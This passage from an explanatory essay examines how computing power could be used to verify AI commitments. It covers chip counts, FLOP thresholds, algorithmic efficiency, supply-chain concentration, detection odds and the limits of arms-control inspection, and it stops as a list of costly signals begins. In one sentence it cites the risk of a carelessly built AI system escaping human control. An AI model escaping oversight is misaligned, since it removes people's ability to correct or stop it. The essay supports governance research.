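# Using computing power to verify AI commitments between states and developers

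## What compute is and how it is measured

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, and by extension the chips that supply it. The most advanced AI systems need tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a city. Nobody can duplicate a hundred thousand chips unnoticed, as they could data or an algorithm. Researchers and governments have therefore asked whether states and companies could check one another's promises about AI through the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists computing power among the most promising places to start.

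### From the chip to the data centre

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. Training and running a model consist mostly of multiplications and additions that can be done in parallel. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that parallel chips are far more effective for this work than the ordinary processor (CPU) in a laptop. Many AI chips descend from graphics processing units, which is why people still call them GPUs. The best known is Nvidia's H100. Google's chips are called TPUs, Amazon's are called Trainium, and Huawei's are called Ascend.

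A server is a computer with a few of these chips, and a rack is a cabinet of servers. A cluster is a set of chips joined by a network fast enough for them to work on one job. A data centre is the building or campus that houses the equipment and supplies power and cooling.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes one such site, a Meta data centre with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and a power supply of 150 megawatts (MW). It has five buildings of about 30 MW each, with four data halls per building. Each server has two AI chips and two CPUs, and each rack has 36 AI chips, so the site has about 2,300 racks of chips. Cables join these racks in pairs, and each has two racks of cooling equipment next to it. One network moves data between the AI chips at 800 gigabits per second per chip, and a slower one connects them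 to everything else.

The company that uses AI chips often does not own them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A promise by either developer about the chips it uses therefore involves a third party, which controls physical access to those chips.

### Training a model and running it

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training is the process of finding them. In the first stage, pretraining, the chips process a huge amount of text, predicting what comes next and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch of errors. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing tasks well, such as solving science problems or writing code. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights to compute answers without changing them.

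Pretraining and inference make different demands on hardware. Pretraining needs the largest number of chips for a single job, and the chips have to work in step. Ardestani and colleagues note that a few slow chips hold up all the rest. Inference takes little compute per answer but a very large amount in total when there are many users, and a developer can spread it over many sites. But the same chips can do either job, and Meta planned its cluster for both, so knowing how many chips are in a building is not enough to tell whether anyone is training a new model there.

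### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP measures the amount of work done, and FLOP/s measures the rate at which hardware does it. Some writers use "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the rate, which often causes confusion. A limit on a training run is naturally expressed in FLOP, and a limit on the size of a cluster in FLOP/s.

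A chip's rate depends on how precisely it stores each number. An H100 does about 10^15 (a thousand trillion) operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. US export rules account for this with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP: operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip offers several bit lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, which is under the limit of 21,000 that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets for case-by-case review of sales to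 China.

To compare clusters of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100s. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that about one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the database opened in 2026.

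The H100-equivalent is a unit used for convenience, as Epoch AI acknowledges. It is based on paper specifications, so two clusters with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ in how much computation they perform in practice.

### A worked example

Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, its peak rate is 10^20 FLOP/s. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Suppose the developer gets 40% of it, a plausible figure for a well-run job. The cluster then does 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and the time it needs to reach 10^26 FLOP is

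10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rule of 10 MW for every 10,000 H100s. That gives 100 MW for this cluster of 100,000, which the Institute for Progress equates to the demand of roughly 75,000 homes. The rule is probably a bit low. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, and Epoch AI warns that a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips once servers, network and cooling are included. The difference between 100 and 130 MW hardly matters for checking a promise, because either is far more than an office block draws.

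The same arithmetic for other sizes, still at 40%:

| H100s | Power (rule of thumb) | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | 7 hours | 3 days |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s was the state of the art in 2024, when Elon Musk's xAI opened one called Colossus 1 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since. If that pace has held through 2026, the largest site is now about sixteen times as powerful and could do the 29-day run in about two days. Newer chips also do more per watt, so the power needed for a given amount of training keeps falling. Ardestani and colleagues credit the GB200 with twice the H100's performance for the same power.

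### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws already use compute thresholds, which are amounts of compute above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses systemic risk, and the developer must assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, reports that California, in SB 53, and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order also set a threshold for whole clusters, 10^20 operations per second together with fast networking. That speed equals the peak rate of the 100,000 H100s above. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

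Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued for using training compute on the grounds that developers were getting more capable models from ever larger training runs, and that many of the new capabilities could do harm as well as good. It also said that regulators would have to update the thresholds and add other measures, which looks right. The present figures are in dispute. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 FLOP as about a hundred times below the leading models, which EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts at roughly 10^27.

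A second weakness, more important here, is that these rules rest on figures the developers report themselves, as Ansari points out. No regulator in the EU, the US or Britain can independently confirm by technical means how much compute went into a model, or whether the developer has disclosed every run.

### Why anyone wants proof

If a state thinks advanced AI is dangerous and holds back alone, it may fall behind its rivals without becoming much safer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that, if its makers are careless, helps terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction or escapes human control. A careful state still faces this danger from other parties' systems, so each side will want proof that the others are holding back too. Verification means gathering evidence that shows whether a party is keeping its commitment.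 The paper calls the party being checked the Prover and the party that checks the Verifier.

When states make promises to each other, no higher authority can compel either side to admit inspectors, and each government has to answer for the companies on its territory as well as for itself. Promises between companies have also been proposed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI developers to adopt "common limits", based partly on how well a model predicts text, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models to an agreed standard. A company has no automatic right to inspect a competitor's data centre, so such a scheme needs an auditor whom both companies accept.

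A company's obligations to a government are the easiest to check, since a government can pass a law, send inspectors and impose fines. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, and that three bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models.

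### Four instruments

Compute can support any of these kinds of promise in four ways. An assurance is a promise about one's own conduct, along with any reasons or evidence offered for believing it. Transparency means letting others see where chips are or what they are used for, without giving them power over the chips. Shared control means that compute cannot be used, or an AI project cannot proceed, unless more than one party consents. Restricted access means withholding chips, chipmaking tools or cloud computing from a party.

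Suppose two rival states promise each other that nobody on their territory will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. One of them has a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

If a commitment rests on an assurance alone, the cluster owner's government announces the limit, perhaps passes a law, and explains why exceeding the limit would be against its own interest. The rival has to judge whether that is credible. The cluster's owner reveals no secrets this way, but a government that was lying could say all the same things.

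Transparency would let the rival count the compute used to train each model. The run in the example takes 100,000 chips for 29 days, or about 69 million chip-hours. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job with the chip-hours it used, and its plan includes auditing. An inspector with such a log could add up the hours behind each model and give a warning as the total neared 69 million. The inspector would also need to know how efficiently the chips ran, because a developer who got 50% of peak performance instead of 40% would reach the threshold after only 56 million chip-hours. The log also covers only declared compute, the chips that the state has reported, so it would miss any work done on undeclared chips.

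Under shared control, the rival could stop a run as well as report it. For instance, the chips might need a new digital permit every few days, valid only if both states sign it, and the rival would refuse to sign once a run came close to 10^26 FLOP. This guarantee is much stronger but also carries much more risk, because a state that can stop a forbidden run may also be able to stop a permitted one during an unrelated dispute.

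Restricting access to chips does not require the consent of the restricted party. The chip supply chain is highly concentrated, so only a handful of states control it. If those states had sold the cluster's owner only 5,000 H100s, the forbidden run would take about nineteen months instead of 29 days. They could also threaten to cut off future sales if the owner broke the promise. But chips already installed would keep working, and an owner with 100,000 of them could finish the run within a month of the last delivery.

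## Why compute might make promises checkable

Checking AI promises through hardware depends on four premises: dangerous capabilities need a lot of compute; that much compute leaves physical traces; few companies can make the chips, so others can count and withhold the supply; and the amount of compute a party uses is evidence of what it is building. Each premise has exceptions, and in 2026 the need for large amounts of compute has come into doubt.

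Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the argument its classic form. They compared compute with the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms (the methods and code used in training) and skilled people, and also with the finished model. They rated each on how easily an outsider can detect it, how easily its holder can exclude others from it, how well anyone can measure it, and how concentrated its supply is:

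| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, but most reflect the fact that people can copy information easily, whereas a chip that one developer is using is unavailable to everyone else. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed.

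### Dangerous capabilities need a lot of compute

Sastry and colleagues conclude that, all else equal, compute is one of the most reliable indicators of an AI system's potential impact. The evidence for this is mostly historical. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023, growing by a factor of 350 million. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers must have got most of the growth by buying more chips. They had good reason to, because researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its developer increases its compute, data and size.

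Specialised models are an exception, because they can be dangerous in one field with far less compute than a general model. The 2023 US executive order tried to allow for this by setting a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times below its general threshold. Sastry and colleagues accept that governments will need tools other than compute for such models.

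A more serious objection is that the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling, because better methods get the same result from fewer operations. Researchers call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition program from 2012, with 44 times less compute. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

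Recent estimates for language models are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

Here C is the model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is the return on extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, each year. By the same estimates, better algorithms alone would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, roughly half of the best models' total improvement of about 0.55 units a year.

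Take the cluster of 100,000 H100s that can reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, then after two years a developer needs 36 times less compute for an equally capable model. About 2,800 H100s could do the job in the same 29 days, using about 3 MW instead of 100. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly gain | Basis for the rate | H100s needed after two years | Power (rule of thumb) |
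| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Low end of the range in Ho and colleagues | 100,000 | 100 MW |
| 1.7 times | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 35,000 | 35 MW |
| 3 times | Older estimate used in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 11,000 | 11 MW |
| 6 times | Central estimate in Ho and colleagues | 2,800 | 2.8 MW |
| 50 times | High end of the range in Ho and colleagues | 40 | 0.04 MW |

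The 2,800 figure deserves little weight. The range is so wide because Ho and colleagues could estimate k from only three families of models, all made by Meta. Two of the families imply fourfold or fivefold gains a year, and the third implies twentyfold gains, which the researchers regard with some suspicion.

The calculation also assumes that a new method helps a small training run as much as a large one. Ho and colleagues did not have the data to test this assumption, and it is probably false. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that many innovations do little at small scale and more as compute grows. His example, with invented numbers, is a design that saves about a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If so, a cheater with a small cluster would miss part of the benefit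 and need more than 2,800 chips. It is hard to say how many more, because AI companies hold the best data.

On the other hand, a rate estimated from data up to 2025 may already be too low. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. They show each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text after pretraining. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen about seven times faster since then. Bigger training runs could explain some of this, and scores on capability tests have not sped up to the same extent.

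In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these include models that set new performance records. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes his warning that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models. Since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. With progress at sixfold a year, that tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of it.

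On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for most agreements that depend on counting compute. One proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If small clusters are enough, publishing the advances helps cheaters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest. Nesov guesses that one of those took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that matching it would still take 10^26 even after a threefold gain in efficiency since then. These figures are informed guesses, but Nesov has a fair point that Anthropic's statement leaves the largest runs undisclosed.

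A better reply, I think, is that developing efficient methods also takes compute, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. By that formula, a laboratory that lost nine-tenths of its research compute but kept all its staff would progress at about 35% of its former speed. An agreement that limited experiments as well as large training runs would therefore slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. The exponents are only one person's modelling choice, though, and AI systems are taking over more of the labour.

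How much a cheater's progress matters also depends on what the agreement is for. Owners of large clusters benefit from better algorithms too, so a cheater with 2,800 chips might reach today's frontier in two years and still be two years behind everyone else. That gap would reassure a state that mainly fears being overtaken by a rival, but not one that fears anyone building a system above some fixed level of danger. A pause is the hardest case, because the leaders stop advancing while the compute needed to catch up with them keeps falling. If that requirement falls sixfold a year, the parties would have to lower a limit of 10^26 FLOP to about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years to hold capability constant. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring must either cover a large share of compute from the start or expand over time.

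### Large amounts of compute leave physical traces

Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, whose servers alone draw more than 25 MW. A site like that needs a grid connection, cooling and building permits, and can cost up to several billion dollars. A small team of inspectors could keep a list of the largest sites, since only about 140 data centres in the world had a power capacity above 100 MW in 2023, according to an estimate cited by Sastry and colleagues.

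A determined state might hide its cluster underground or inside another industrial plant. Sastry and colleagues note that underground data centres exist, although as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated one for an AI supercomputer. Ansari points out that infrared imaging can still detect the heat a hidden cluster must release.

Inspectors can use electricity records to find a large computing site, but once there they need other evidence of what it is used for. Weather and climate models, molecular simulations and financial modelling also use a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based test would misclassify them as AI training.

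Size is the bigger problem. A developer can spread training over many small sites, though this makes it less efficient. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends countering this with whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and memory and compute thresholds for clusters. Better algorithms add to the difficulty by reducing the number of chips needed, even when they are all in one place. A cluster of 2,800 H100s draws about as much power as a modest commercial data centre, and there are thousands of those. The size of the smallest facility that satellites can find is therefore important to any agreement.

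Chips leave evidence even before anyone switches them on, because ordering, paying for, shipping and installing them all create records and witnesses. A small hidden cluster may be nearly invisible from above but still show up as a gap between the number of chips factories made and the number owners can account for.

### Few companies can make the chips

Making an advanced AI chip takes several steps, and very few firms can do any one of them. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip. A contract manufacturer then prints the design onto silicon, using machines that work with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The finished processor goes into a package with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

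ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. They put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs at over 90%. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, have made nearly all the high-bandwidth memory.

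These market shares are several years old, and some steps are more concentrated than others. Google and Amazon now have large numbers of AI chips made to their own designs, so Nvidia's sales records would no longer give a nearly complete count. But rival designers still depend on the same few manufacturers as Nvidia, so a registry that began at the factory would cover their chips as easily as Nvidia's.

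China is the main exception. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, has produced Huawei's Ascend chips with an older generation of equipment instead of EUV machines. Sastry and colleagues mention that this kind of substitution significantly reduces efficiency. Chinese output has nonetheless grown, partly in response to export controls, and foreign suppliers cannot count or withhold chips that a state makes at home. The state could still agree to let inspectors into its factories, which are large and few. So Chinese production weakens the threat to cut off supply more than it weakens the possibility of counting chips jointly.

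Ansari argues that time is short. Some proposals would build monitoring functions into chips, which would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The supply chain may be less concentrated after those five and a half to eight years.

The accuracy a count needs depends on the size of the secret cluster it has to reveal. A cluster of 100,000 chips would be one in 150 of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted, so a count with an error of half a percent should reveal that it was missing. A cluster of 2,800 would be about one in 5,400. To notice that, the parties would need an error below 0.02% across chips already scattered among many owners and countries, some of them broken, resold or in storage. I doubt that any registry would achieve this for chips sold before it existed.

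### The amount of compute is evidence of what someone is building

Knowing how much compute a party has used helps inspectors rule out some models more than it helps them identify what the party trained. A party with very little compute probably cannot have trained a leading model, provided that the inspectors are not too far wrong about the best available algorithms. But a party with a great deal may have trained nothing remarkable, because large training runs are a sophisticated engineering challenge and need talented researchers (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

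Scaling laws make the link between compute and capability fairly tight for pretraining, but what happens afterwards loosens it. Anthropic compares models on an internal index that combines the results of many capability tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127 on this index and its later reasoning model o3 scored 149, although their pretraining losses were about the same. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, also had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a worse score, 137. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is not small, but smaller differences may mean little because the tests did not all use the same settings.

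This is a strong objection to a limit on pretraining alone. Kaplan warns that such a limit would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. The objection is weaker against a limit on total compute, because reinforcement learning also runs on chips, and inspectors can include its chip-hours in the total if the agreement says they count.

Two other techniques, fine-tuning and distillation, are harder to deal with. Fine-tuning gives an existing model further training, often a small amount, and distillation trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ansari lists both as ways to get around a compute threshold. In each case the developer benefits from compute that somebody else used earlier, so a complete and accurate log of the developer's own chips could still show only a small fraction of the compute behind the model.

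Running a model is also harder to control through chips than training one. Training may take 100,000 chips for a month, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of the trained model takes perhaps a few dozen. If the developer publishes the file containing the model's weights, anyone can download it, and if a spy steals it, the thief can skip training. In either case, counting chips won't show who has the model, and withholding chips won't stop a party that needs so few.

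Sastry and colleagues treat this as a reason to regulate the development of AI as well as its use. Once many people have copies of a model, regulators cannot realistically find them all, and a single copy might do great harm, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen. Training happens earlier, when the activity is still large-scale and limited to a few developers. I find this argument convincing for models that do not exist yet, but it is too late to apply it to a model whose weights are already public.

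Large-scale use of a model, unlike small-scale use, takes a lot of hardware. Google estimated that running models took 60% of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, even though it was also training many models at the time. Inspectors who monitor compute could therefore check a promise not to deploy a model widely, or not to run a million copies of it on research, but not a promise never to run it at all.

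### How far chips resemble uranium

Many writers compare AI chips with fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that several treat the chip supply chain as the counterpart of fissile material.

Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in ways that matter for verification. A would-be bomb maker can learn the physics from books but must still get hold of the material, and enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants that few states have. Advanced chips are also difficult to make, and a party needs many of them at once. Both have civilian as well as dangerous uses, so a general ban would sacrifice large civilian benefits, and inspectors have to check quantities and purposes instead.

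An inventory of chips tells inspectors less than an inventory of uranium. A bomb contains its uranium, so inspectors who account for all the uranium have accounted for the bombs. But the chips that train a model are separate from it, so their owner can finish a forbidden run, show inspectors every chip, and keep the weights on a few disks. Inspectors therefore need to know how the owner used the chips over time. Chips are also harder to find, because uranium and plutonium are radioactive, while a chip in storage gives off nothing that detectors could pick up.

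Hatz collects further points that critics have raised. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. Chip inspectors would examine the ordinary business equipment of some of the world's largest companies, which would worry about their trade secrets, whereas inspectors of enrichment plants deal with a small number of facilities, many of them run by states.

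The most important difference for verification is probably how stable the quantities are. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. Better weapon designs have reduced the material needed, but far more slowly than sixfold a year. Unlike the agency, the parties to a compute agreement cannot base their accounting on a stable figure.

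Leaks make this worse. Hatz describes work by the philosopher Toby Ord on how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Ord expects that key ideas in AI would leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos. The Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium after its spies delivered the design, whereas a state that steals a better training algorithm immediately needs fewer chips.

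## Assurances: when a promise to hold back is believable

Inspecting chips requires equipment, trained people and the other side's permission, none of which are needed to make a promise. Nearly all the AI commitments that states and companies made in 2026 are promises with little or no inspection behind them. Whether a rival should believe such a promise depends on what its maker would gain by breaking it and how likely the rival is to find out in time.

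An assurance, or promise about one's own conduct, can come with good evidence or none. The earlier example was a state with 100,000 H100s that promises to train no model above 10^26 FLOP. If it only announces the limit, it has made a bare declaration, which a cheater could make just as easily. If it also sells half its chips abroad, it has sent a costly signal, meaning an act that hurts a party more if it plans to cheat than if it plans to comply. A state that wants only permitted runs loses some capacity by the sale, but a state planning the forbidden run now needs 58 days for it instead of 29. The promise becomes a verified commitment once a rival or a neutral agency can gather its own evidence, for example by reading the cluster's job logs, instead of relying on what the owner chooses to show.

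### When trust is enough

Game theorists distinguish two situations in which rivals might hold back together. In an assurance game, each side prefers mutual restraint as long as it trusts the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side is tempted to cheat even if it trusts the other completely. Suppose two states each choose whether to hold back or race, and give each outcome a score:

| Outcome for one state | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
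| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races while the other holds back | 5 | 10 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back while the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, a state races only because it fears that the other will. If x is the probability that the other holds back, holding back earns 6x on average and racing earns 5x + 2(1 − x). Holding back is therefore better once x is above two-thirds. A state that is 60% confident that the other will hold back would still race, but an explanation, a friendly gesture or a record of kept promises could be enough to change its decision.

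Assurances like these don't work in the prisoner's dilemma, where a state scores 10 by racing and 6 by holding back if its rival holds back, and 2 by racing and 0 by holding back if its rival races. Even a state that everyone trusts cannot secure a deal through assurances, because it would still be wrong to trust its rival. To reach a deal, the parties have to change the scores.

Which game describes AI depends on what leaders think advanced AI will do. They have little to gain from building it first if they expect a badly controlled system to harm its makers along with everyone else, but a great deal to gain if they expect the first state to dominate the rest. The US government has acted on both views. President Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and his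 government has also agreed with China to talk about shared risks. Since neither state can observe what the other's leaders believe, a cautious state will plan for the prisoner's dilemma.

### How much detection a deal needs

The usual way to change the scores is to make cheating risky. Let R be the payoff from mutual restraint, T the payoff from cheating undetected, and D the payoff from cheating when the rival finds out in time. If the rival finds out with probability p, a cheater can expect pD + (1 − p)T. Restraint pays when

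R ≥ pD + (1 − p)T

and rearranging gives the chance of detection that the deal needs:

p ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − D)

With the scores above, T is 10 and R is 6. If detection simply ends the deal, both sides race and D is 2. The inspectors then need a 50% chance of catching a cheater. Other values give very different answers:

| Situation | T | R | D | Detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 10 | 6 | 2 | 50% |
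| Undetected cheating pays twice as much | 20 | 6 | 2 | 78% |
| The same, with a heavy penalty for cheating | 20 | 6 | −10 | 47% |
| Restraint is worth more | 10 | 9 | 2 | 12.5% |
| A detected cheater does as well as a compliant state | 10 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure a government's T. But the example shows that an agreement that works for today's AI may fail later, because more capable systems make cheating more rewarding. Besides improving inspection, the parties can agree on penalties, or share the benefits of AI so that restraint is worth more.

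The formula gives a bare minimum because it assumes that each state is certain the other will comply. In the starting case with p at 50%, cheating and complying are both worth 6, so the slightest doubt about the other side makes cheating the better choice. If p is 75%, cheating is worth only 4 on average, and a state does better by holding back as long as it sees at least an even chance that its rival will too. Inspection this good turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which reassurance can help.

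The formula also leaves out false alarms. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state one time in ten, and the deal collapses each time, the state's average payoff falls from 6 to 5.6, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 50% to 55%.

### Why detection must come before breakout

Breakout time is how long a party needs, after it starts to cheat, to gain what the agreement was meant to prevent. Only detection within that time counts towards p. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after it ends, the cheater already has the model and keeps most of T.

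The forbidden run on 100,000 H100s takes 29 days, which leaves time for four weekly inspections. If each has an independent chance q of noticing the run, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^4. To reach 50% overall, each inspection needs a 16% chance, and to reach 78% it needs 31%. But the rival also needs time to confirm the finding and respond. If that takes two weeks, only the first two inspections are early enough to help, and each needs a 29% chance to reach 50% overall or 53% to reach 78%.

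The same calculation gives the value of the costly signal described earlier. With half the chips gone, the run takes 58 days and six inspections come early enough, so each needs only an 11% or 22% chance of detecting it. But the largest site in 2026 could probably finish the run in about two days, so weekly inspectors would usually arrive too late. For such a site, the parties need continuous monitoring or a way to stop the chips.

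Repeated inspections help less if they share a blind spot. If a cheater trains on undeclared compute in a building the inspectors do not know about, the tenth inspection is no more likely to detect it than the first.

### When inspection shows too much

States could raise p by admitting more inspectors, but they rarely want to. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this reluctance. Arms control deals are very rare, even though a deal could leave both rivals just as secure for less money. They argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the state being inspected. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the rivals keep arming.

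They find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq's rulers had reason to fear that inspectors looking for banned weapons would also learn where the regime's leaders and guards were, information the United States wanted. The Soviet Union long treated inspection on its soil as spying. In 1972, the superpowers chose to limit missile launchers, which each could count with its own satellites.

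In the scores used above, a deal is worth four points more than a race (6 against 2), so no state should accept inspections that reduce its security by more than four points. Doubling T raises the detection needed from 50% to 78%, which probably means more intrusive inspections. The deal's advantage over a race stays at four points, so a stronger temptation to cheat leaves less room for a deal.

AI data centres fit the theory well. To prove that a state has kept to a limit on training, inspectors must learn how many chips it has, how long they ran and on what kind of work. They could easily also learn the layout of the power and cooling systems, which would help a saboteur; weaknesses in the network; the training methods that let a developer do more with fewer chips; or the work of military and commercial customers in the same building. The worst leak would be the model's weights. Unlike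 a nuclear inspector, who can measure a stock of uranium without taking any, an inspector who copied the weights would leave with a working model that could run on a few dozen chips.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when outsiders cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI chips meet both conditions, so inspectors would have to look closely at many things that have nothing to do with the agreement.

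How much an inspection exposes depends on what the parties promised. Counting the chips in known buildings reveals fairly little, since satellites already show where the largest sites are, but the count does not show what the chips did. Engineers are working on ways to confirm what kind of job a chip ran without revealing the code or the weights. If they succeed, deals that Coe and Vaynman's theory now rules out could become possible. A neutral inspectorate would also help, because its staff need not share what they see with the rival.

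### Signals that cost something

A state or company that will not admit inspectors can still make its promises more believable by paying for them. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe four ways of doing so:

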